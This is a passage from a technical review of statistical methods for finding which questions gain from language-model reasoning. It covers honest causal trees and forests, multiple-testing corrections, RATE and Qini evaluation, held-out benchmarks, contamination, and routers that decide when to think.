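Suppose an experimenter runs 1,000 questions with and without reasoning and records 40 yes-or-no features, each of which is true of half the questions and unrelated to the others. Reasoning adds 20 points on calculations and nothing on other questions. The other 39 features, such as whether the question mentions a person's name, make no difference to the effect of reasoning. Within any group, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 50 points. The experimenter fits a tree with two levels of splits, which gives four leaves. The figures below are typical results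 calculated from the normal distribution, not the output of a single random run.

First, the experimenter uses all 1,000 questions both to choose the leaves and to measure the effects. The first split is almost certain to be correct, because the difference between calculations and other questions is 20 points with a standard error of 3.2, while the largest difference on an irrelevant feature is typically about 8 points.

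At the second level, no feature matters among the 500 questions that are not calculations, but the program still picks the one with the largest difference. Each difference has a standard error of 4.5 points, and the largest of 39 is typically 2.4 standard errors, or about 11 points. If that feature were the only one tested, its p value would be about .02. The program makes the same mistake among the calculations, usually with a different feature.

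In the honest version, the experimenter uses 500 questions to choose the leaves and the other 500 to measure the effects:

| Leaf | True gain | Typical estimate, same data used twice | Average estimate, honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, first irrelevant feature present | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Calculation, first irrelevant feature absent | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Other, second irrelevant feature present | 0 | 5 | 0 |
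| Other, second irrelevant feature absent | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Honest estimation does not stop the program from making the false splits. The false difference among the non-calculation questions typically grows to about 15 points in the first half of the data, because there are fewer questions. But the second half was not used to choose the split, so there the same split shows an average difference of zero.

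If we use the same data to choose a feature and to estimate the difference it makes, a 95% confidence interval for a false difference contains the true value of zero only if none of the 39 irrelevant features is significant, which happens 0.95³⁹ = 14% of the time. An honest interval, which is estimated on separate data, contains zero 95% of the time.

Honest estimates are less precise. Each one in the table has a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 if there were 250 questions per leaf. Halving the data also makes real features harder to find. If calculations gained only 10 points more than other questions, a search of all 1,000 questions would choose the right feature for the first split about 75% of the time, and a search of 500 would do so about 44% of the time. But when the full search chose the right feature, it would slightly overstate the difference, at about 11 points on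 average.

### False discoveries and corrections

The same arithmetic applies when an experimenter tests one feature after another without a tree. With 39 irrelevant features and a threshold of .05, about two will appear significant by chance, and there is an 86% chance that at least one will. Wager and Athey write that medical researchers fear this kind of repeated searching, which is why clinical trial protocols name the subgroups in advance.

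Naming the groups first also allows a prediction to fail. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* sorted its benchmarks in advance, using a theory about how much sequential computation they need. The predicted gains appeared on GSM8K and MATH, but a stronger prediction failed: chain of thought did not hurt performance on MMLU and ARC-Challenge as expected. If the researchers had grouped the benchmarks after seeing the scores, they could have chosen groups that fit the theory.

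A search without such a theory can use one of three common corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%. With 40 features, the threshold becomes .05/40 = .00125. This strict threshold misses many real but moderate differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among all those reported. The experimenter ranks the p values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with k × .05/40. Suppose the five smallest are .0002, .001, .003, .004 and .02. Their thresholds are .00125, .0025, .00375, .005 and .00625, so the first four pass, whereas only the first two would pass the Bonferroni correction. This procedure suits a first search whose results will be tested further, since a few false leads do little harm.

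A permutation test repeats the whole search on data with no real pattern. The experimenter shuffles the paired differences among the questions, runs the same search and records the best result, then repeats this at least a thousand times. A real finding should beat at least 95% of these shuffled results. The test is useful when features overlap, such as the number of steps, the length of the question and the count of numbers. Forty overlapping features give fewer independent chances of a false pattern than forty unrelated ones, and the test accounts for this automatically.

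Honest estimation reduces the problem but does not remove it. Athey and Imbens say that researchers can report intervals for the discovered groups "without concern about multiple testing", but this is true only of each interval separately. If a tree has 20 leaves, each with a 95% interval, on average one interval will miss the true effect. Reporting only the most striking leaf brings the problem back, as does trying ten random divisions of the data and keeping the most interesting tree. The experimenter should correct for the number of leaves and fix the division in advance.

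### Causal forests and their confidence intervals

A single tree is unstable because a slightly different set of questions may change the first split, and with it everything below. A causal forest, which Wager and Athey developed, averages the results of many trees. For each tree, the program draws a random subsample of the questions, uses half of it to choose the splits and the other half to measure the effects. It also randomly restricts which features each tree may split on, which makes the trees less alike. The estimated gain for a new question is the average of the effects measured in the leaves where it falls, one from each tree. Because the division is different for every tree, the forest can use the same question to choose splits in some trees and to measure effects in others, so it wastes less data than a single honest tree.

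A confidence interval depends on how much the estimate would change with different data. This can be calculated from the forest itself because each tree's subsample leaves out many questions. For each question, the program calculates how strongly the trees' estimates depend on whether their subsample included it. It then adds up the squares of these sensitivities and applies a small correction to get the variance. Wager and Athey prove that the resulting intervals are accurate in large samples if the trees are honest and the effect changes smoothly with the features.

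The forest's confidence intervals can be too narrow in samples of realistic size. In one simulation, only two features mattered, and the effect rose steeply when both were high. With 10,000 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time when the forest had only those two features, but 73% when it also had six irrelevant ones. The forest averages each case with its neighbours, so it underestimates the effect where it is largest. Applied to chain of thought, it would tend to understate the gain on the questions where reasoning helps most, and using a 768-number embedding would probably make this worse.

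There are also theoretical limits to what a few large groups can reveal. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) proves that shallow causal trees, even honest ones, can give the wrong effect at some feature values no matter how much data they have. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) likewise shows that standard trees are not guaranteed to be accurate everywhere. An honest interval for "calculations with more than three steps" applies to the average gain in that group, and reasoning may help much more, or not at all, on a particular question.

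### When honesty costs accuracy

Honest estimation is the default in widely used causal forest software, but it is not always the best choice. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compared honest forests with forests that used the same data to choose splits and to estimate effects. The comparison used 7,500 partly simulated data sets, each with about 4,800 people and 58 features. The researchers simulated the outcomes, so they knew each person's true expected effect.

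Honest forests were less accurate than forests that used the data twice in about three-quarters of the 7,004 data sets where at least one method could detect any variation. To match those forests, they needed up to 27% more data where effects varied most relative to the noise, and about 7% less where effects varied least. As the example with 40 features illustrates, a tree with half the data more often misses a feature that matters. When the pattern is strong, this reduces accuracy more than the exaggeration that honesty prevents, but when the pattern is weak, the exaggeration is the larger problem. The forests that used the data twice also made the worst errors, in a small share of data sets.

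Athey and Imbens had found a similar loss of accuracy for single trees. In their simulations, the mean squared error was 7% to 24% lower when a tree used all 1,000 observations for both purposes than when it used 500 for each.

Hou and Fernández-Loría conclude that whether to use honest estimation should depend on the goal. A router only needs to predict the gain on each question well, so its developer can fit both kinds of forest and keep the one that predicts better on held-out questions. Paired data make this comparison easy because the difference is measured on every held-out question. A published claim that reasoning helps on one kind of question and not on another needs correct confidence intervals, so honest estimation is worth using even if it predicts less accurately. The same project can use one forest for the router and another for the claim.

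They also suggest checking first whether variation in the effect can be detected. In 496 of the 7,500 data sets, neither kind of forest passed a test for such variation, although the true effects did vary. If the same happened with a set of benchmark questions, collecting more data or comparing a few groups chosen in advance would help the experimenter more than choosing between the two kinds of forest.

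## Does a discovered pattern hold on new questions and new models?

A causal tree or forest predicts, from a question's features, how much reasoning will help. To test whether these predictions hold beyond the questions used to build it, an experimenter stops adjusting the tree or forest, runs the model on new questions with and without reasoning, and compares the predicted gains with the actual ones.

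### Ranking new questions by predicted gain

*Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) argues that no general method can reliably estimate the effect for every combination of many features. Averages over a few large groups are much easier to measure, and they are valid however the rule made its predictions. The experimenter sorts the new questions by predicted gain, divides them into equal-sized groups and measures the average gain in each group, called a sorted-group effect.

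In this invented example, 1,000 new questions form five groups of 200, and all gains are in percentage points:

| Group | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Average gain in this group and those above | Gain over all 1,000 questions if only these groups get reasoning | The same, with questions chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 4 |
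| 3 | 10 | 8 | 17.7 | 10.6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 13.8 | 11.0 | 8 |
| 5 | −12 | −5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |

If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, each group's gain has a standard error of 3.5 points. The top group gained 35 points more than the bottom group, far more than chance would explain, but the bottom group's 5-point loss could be noise.

*Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (Imai and Li, 2023) provides one test of whether all the groups have the same true effect and another of whether the effects follow the predicted order. With paired data, a simple version of the first test divides each group's distance from the average gain of 10 by the standard error, then adds up the squares. The total here is about 57. If the five true gains were equal, it would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time.

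The best-linear-predictor test fits a straight line to the actual gains as a function of the predicted ones. If all the questions in a group have the same predicted gain, the line is

actual gain = 10 + 0.68 × (predicted gain − 12),

where 10 and 12 are the average actual and predicted gains. A slope of 0 would mean that the predictions contain no information about where reasoning helps, and a slope of 1 that the gains vary as much as predicted. The slope of 0.68 has a standard error of 0.09, so the rule found a real pattern but exaggerated it by roughly half. The line can also correct new predictions: a predicted gain of 40 points becomes 29.

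### What a ranking is worth

Someone who can afford reasoning on only some questions needs to know how well the rule ranks them. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start from the quantity

TOC(u) = average gain in the top share u of the ranking − average gain overall.

In the example, it is 30 − 10 = 20 points for the top fifth of the questions, 12.5 for the top two-fifths and zero for all of them. A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted average over every possible share:

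RATE = ∫ α(u) × TOC(u) du, for u from 0 to 1.

With α(u) = 1, the RATE is the area under the TOC curve, which is 10.5 points in the example. With α(u) = u, it is the Qini coefficient, a measure from marketing. The Qini curve plots the total gain against the share of questions that get reasoning, as in the fifth column of the table, and the coefficient is the area between that curve and the line for random choice. When two-fifths of the questions get reasoning, the curve is 9 − 4 = 5 points above the line, which equals 0.4 × 12.5. The coefficient is 3.3 points.

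Both measures are zero if the ranking is unrelated to the gain. The area under the TOC curve depends heavily on the very top of the ranking, so it suits cases where reasoning helps on only a small set of questions. The Qini coefficient gives equal weight to the top and the bottom, so it suits cases where the gain changes gradually along the ranking.

A RATE depends only on the ranking, so it can compare a rule that predicts the gain from reasoning with one that predicts difficulty.

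### Why one random split is not enough

Experimenters often have no second set of questions, so they build the rule on half of the data and test it on the other half. The result can depend on how the questions are split. Suppose 500 of 1,000 questions are used for testing, and the rule ranks them into five groups of 100. Suppose also that the top and bottom groups differ by 14 points on average over all possible splits. Even if every split produced the same ranking, the choice of test questions would typically move that difference by about 5 points. One split could give 9 points (p = .20) and another 19 (p = .007). The rule also changes from split to split, which adds more variation.

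Fixing the split in advance stops researchers from picking a convenient one, but that split may still be unusual. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure over many random splits and report the medians of the estimates, p values and confidence limits. They count a result as significant at the .05 level only if the median p value is below .025. The threshold is stricter because splits of the same data tend to produce similar errors, so even if there is no pattern, at least half of the p values can fall below .025 with a probability of up to 5%.

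Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, averages the estimates instead. The experimenter divides the questions into, say, ten parts, builds the rule on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Each rule can then use 90% of the data, and the tests together use all of it. Repeating the process with new divisions makes the average more stable. Because each question helps to build some rules and test others, the usual standard errors do not apply, so Fava derives new ones. The simple version can still give intervals that are too narrow when comparing two models, so Fava provides a separate method for such comparisons. Fava also measures how likely another researcher would be to get a similar p value from the same data with different splits.

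### Seventeen methods and two stroke trials

Medical data give a reason for caution. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) applied 17 methods, including the T-, S- and X-learners and causal forests, to two trials of aspirin after a stroke, the International Stroke Trial (19,435 patients) and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (21,106 patients). They built each model on two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest, then tested models from each trial on the other.

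One of their measures, the c-for-benefit, shows how well a model ranks patients by how much they benefit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the International Stroke Trial, some of the results were:

| Method | Patients used to build the model | Unseen patients |
|---|---|---|
| T-learner with random forests | 0.972 | 0.491 |
| X-learner with random forests | 0.890 | 0.496 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 |
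| T-learner with logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 |

On unseen patients, all 17 methods scored between 0.491 and 0.524. Of the 16 methods scored on a separate measure of accuracy, 14 did worse than predicting the same benefit for everyone. No method generalized from one trial to the other either. Many of the models could predict which patients would do badly, but not which ones aspirin would help.

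These results do not show that the methods can never work, because there may have been little variation to find. Aspirin prevented death or dependency in only about one patient in a hundred, and its effect may hardly vary with the recorded features. In simulations with 20,000 patients where the effect did vary, several logistic regression methods estimated it accurately and causal forests did poorly, but the simulated effects followed a logistic formula, which favoured the logistic methods. Yadlowsky and colleagues likewise found no significant variation in two blood-pressure trials but clear variation in some advertising campaigns.

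Language models are a more promising case because the effect of reasoning ranges from about zero to 60 points across benchmarks, and experimenters can test each question with and without reasoning. But a rule that does very well on the questions used to build it could still be worthless on new ones, as the score of 0.972 shows.

### Leaving out whole datasets and model families

A random split of questions is too easy a test if both halves contain the same benchmarks. A rule could learn to predict a large gain whenever it recognises the style of a GSM8K problem, without learning anything about other mathematics. A harder test is to build the rule on all the benchmarks but one, test it on the held-out benchmark, and repeat this for each benchmark. The experimenter should also calculate the Qini coefficient within each held-out benchmark, because a rule may correctly predict that reasoning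 helps more on one benchmark than on another and still fail to rank the questions within either by how much reasoning helps.

Ariel and colleagues held back a whole benchmark, HotpotQA, in this way until the end. Many models reason even when asked for only the answer. On MATH-500, forcing an immediate answer therefore reversed which of two models gained more from a chain of thought in 84 of 406 pairs. A simple correction, based on how many of a model's answers were long, reduced the reversals to 24 pairs. The correction did not help on HotpotQA, where many correct answers are long names, so a long answer was no longer a sign of reasoning.

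Training a model to skip unnecessary thinking can also save fewer tokens on questions unlike its training data. Aggarwal and colleagues tested one such method, AdaptThink, and found that it cut thinking tokens by 37% on non-mathematical questions, compared with 82% on mathematical ones. They suggest that training on mathematics may not always carry over to other subjects.

The same test should then leave out whole families of models. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so success on a second Qwen model is weak evidence that a pattern will hold for Llama or Gemma. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 models from only five families, which for this purpose is closer to five independent cases than to 29. A pattern across models should also hold when the experimenter obtains the direct answers in a different way. On MATH-500, larger models gained more from a chain of thought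 in seven of eight series of models when the researchers requested a direct answer, but in only four when they forced one.

### Why a pattern can vanish on a stronger model

A stronger model may no longer need to write out the steps. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept a laboratory sample, reject it or continue work on it. They scored each decision by its expected loss compared with the best choice, on a scale where accepting a good sample was worth 1 and accepting a bad one −1. Thinking cut Haiku's average loss from 0.268 to 0.057. For Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, the loss was 0.062 with almost no thinking and 0.047 with thinking, but the difference was not significant after correction for two tests. Sonnet with almost no thinking was already about as good as Haiku with thinking, so it could not have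 gained as much as a rule based on Haiku would have predicted.

Alternatively, the stronger model may still need the steps but write them without being told to. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models that Ariel and colleagues tested, scored only 2.7 points higher on MATH-500 with a chain of thought than when asked to answer directly. Even then, it wrote long answers to 79% of the questions. When the researchers began its direct answer for it and stopped it after 16 tokens, the gain from a chain of thought was 16.0 points.

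Patterns can also appear as models improve. If a weak model fails a set of very hard problems with or without reasoning, reasoning gives it no gain, but a stronger model may solve many of them by reasoning. Harmful effects may not carry over between models. Larni and colleagues tested two models with and without thinking, and thinking made only one of them clearly worse at palindromes. A rule should therefore include the model's accuracy without reasoning, measured in separate runs, as a feature, and experimenters should retest the rule on each new model.

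### Benchmarks the model has already seen

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers may be in a model's training data. Memorised answers can make the gain from reasoning look smaller. Suppose a model would get 30% of a benchmark right by answering directly and 80% with reasoning, but has memorised the answers to 40% of the questions. It would score 0.6 × 30% + 40% = 58% directly and 0.6 × 80% + 40% = 88% with reasoning, so the gain would fall from 50 points to 30. Contamination could instead make the gain look larger if the training data included worked solutions that the model can recite only when it writes at length.

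Holding back half of the benchmark does not protect against contamination, since the model may have memorised that half too. Contamination can also produce a false effect modifier. Reasoning may seem to help more on new benchmarks than on old ones because the model remembers the old answers. Aggarwal and colleagues reduce this risk by generating most of their questions with programs or language models, which lets them replace old questions with new ones of the same kind. An experimenter can also change the numbers or names in a public benchmark and check whether reasoning still helps as much.

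### Thinking only where it should pay

The practical test applies three policies to the same new questions: always reason, never reason, and reason only where the rule predicts a large enough gain. In the example of five groups, let accuracy without reasoning be 66%, and let a reply average 100 tokens without reasoning and 2,000 with it:

| Policy | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 66% | 100 |
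| Reason on a random 40% | 70% | 860 |
| Reason on the top two groups | 75% | 860 |
| Always reason | 76% | 2,000 |

The rule keeps nine-tenths of the gain and uses less than half the tokens. The value of a right answer determines whether the last point is worth the extra cost. If a right answer is worth 10 cents and reasoning costs an extra cent, reasoning is worth using where it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. The experimenter should apply this threshold to the corrected predictions, since the raw ones exaggerate the differences.

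Several systems choose when to think. The router in *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) is trained on paired fast and slow runs. A question counts as needing slow reasoning if only the slow run was right, and as not needing it if the fast run was right. Questions on which both runs failed are left out, so the router isn't directly trained to skip slow reasoning when it would fail anyway. Other systems leave the choice to the model. In *Switch-Reasoner* (2026), which works with images and text, the model either answers or calls thinking as a tool. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026), the first token after the marker that opens the reasoning determines whether the model thinks at length or answers immediately. Training a model to choose is not easy. In *Ada-RS* (2026), a simple form of training on preferred replies left the model thinking every time, and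 the researchers had to filter the training examples for efficiency to change this.

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, compared many such methods on the same models and benchmarks. For Qwen3.5-9B, the results included a router that they trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Questions | Never think | Always think | Trained router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
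| MATH500 | 500 | 86.8% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 53.3% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 53.0% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 167 | 35.9% | 21.6% | 30.5% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 366 | 32.8% | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| Average of the five | | 52.4% | 50.9% | 54.6% |
| Average tokens | | 5,500 | 16,400 | 5,000 |

The averages printed in the paper are all 10 points lower than these benchmark scores imply, but the differences between the policies are the same.

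The router was more accurate than always thinking and used 69% fewer tokens. Its advantage over never thinking is much less certain, because almost all of it comes from AIME, where the router solved six more of the 30 problems. It did worse than never thinking on both programming benchmarks. If every question counts equally, never thinking scored about 58%, the router 57% and always thinking 54%. The router also used fewer tokens on AIME than either fixed policy, probably because it could choose thinking with a limited budget. The model averaged 12,800 tokens on AIME even with thinking off, so "never think" is not direct answering here either.

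Thinking may have done badly on programming because replies hit the 32,768-token limit. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, averaged 26,600 tokens across the benchmarks with thinking on. Turning thinking on changed each model's average accuracy by between −7 and +25 points across the six models. The two models that gained the most were the two that wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens with thinking off, which would make sense if the others were already reasoning in their replies. A router built for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

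Aggarwal and colleagues tested a public router that judges whether a question is simple or complex. Averaged over several Qwen3 models, it scored 41.7% on their hard problems, compared with 45.9% for always thinking and 13.7% for never thinking, so it kept 87% of the gain from thinking. On simple questions it still used 57% of the thinking tokens. Their benchmark favours a router because its questions are mostly very easy or very hard.

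The test should also match how people will use the model. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain of thought with only a third of its models and picks those that gain most from it. If the team measured gains over forced direct answers but then used the models with requested direct answers, the models it picked gained 13.1 points less on MATH-500 than those it would have picked by measuring gains over requested direct answers.

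### When the answer has a deadline

When a late answer is useless, response time matters as well as accuracy and cost. Barazandeh and colleagues simulated an automated laboratory that must accept or reject a sample by a fixed time, and that rejects it if the model's answer is late. An answer therefore adds value only if it arrives in time and leads to a better result than rejecting the sample would.

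They recorded Haiku 5.5's answers to 1,200 new decisions with and without thinking, then calculated what would have happened under a 2.1-second deadline. About 45% of the thinking answers would have arrived in time. Those answers improved on rejection by 0.051 on average, while the late ones would have improved on it by 0.251. Of the answers that were in time, 96% had used no thinking tokens even though thinking was on, so the deadline mostly removed the answers in which the model had reasoned.

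Multiplying the share of answers in time by the average value of an answer therefore gives the wrong result. When every answer is valid, the error is

t × (1 − t) × (v_late − v_on time),

where t is the share in time and v is the average value of the late or timely answers. Here it is 0.4525 × 0.5475 × (0.2511 − 0.0509) = 0.050. The simple calculation predicts a value of 0.073 per decision, but thinking delivered 0.023. Comparing only similar decisions reduced the prediction to 0.047, still twice the true value. Answers without thinking delivered about 0.048, so on these decisions thinking was the worse choice, although its answers were much better when time did not matter.

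A repeat with 300 new decisions reproduced the overestimate but not the ranking. Thinking came out slightly ahead, by an amount that could be due to chance. The size of the effect also depends on the model. In a separate experiment, raising the deadline from 2.1 to 60 seconds increased thinking's advantage by 0.118 for Haiku and by 0.015 for Sonnet 5.5, where the increase was not significant.

The experimenter can build the deadline into the outcome by scoring a late answer as whatever the system does when it has no answer, then calculating sorted-group effects and the Qini curve from those scores. The response times must be measured under realistic conditions, because a busy server is slower. When Barazandeh and colleagues sent 56 simultaneous requests to one graphics processor instead of 8, the share of Qwen3-8B's thinking answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

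A system can also request an answer with thinking and one without at the same time, and use the thinking one if it arrives in time. On recorded answers, this did slightly better than the better single mode at each deadline, by 0.008 per decision, but cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. In a live test with 600 new decisions, the improvement was 0.0125, but the confidence interval included zero.
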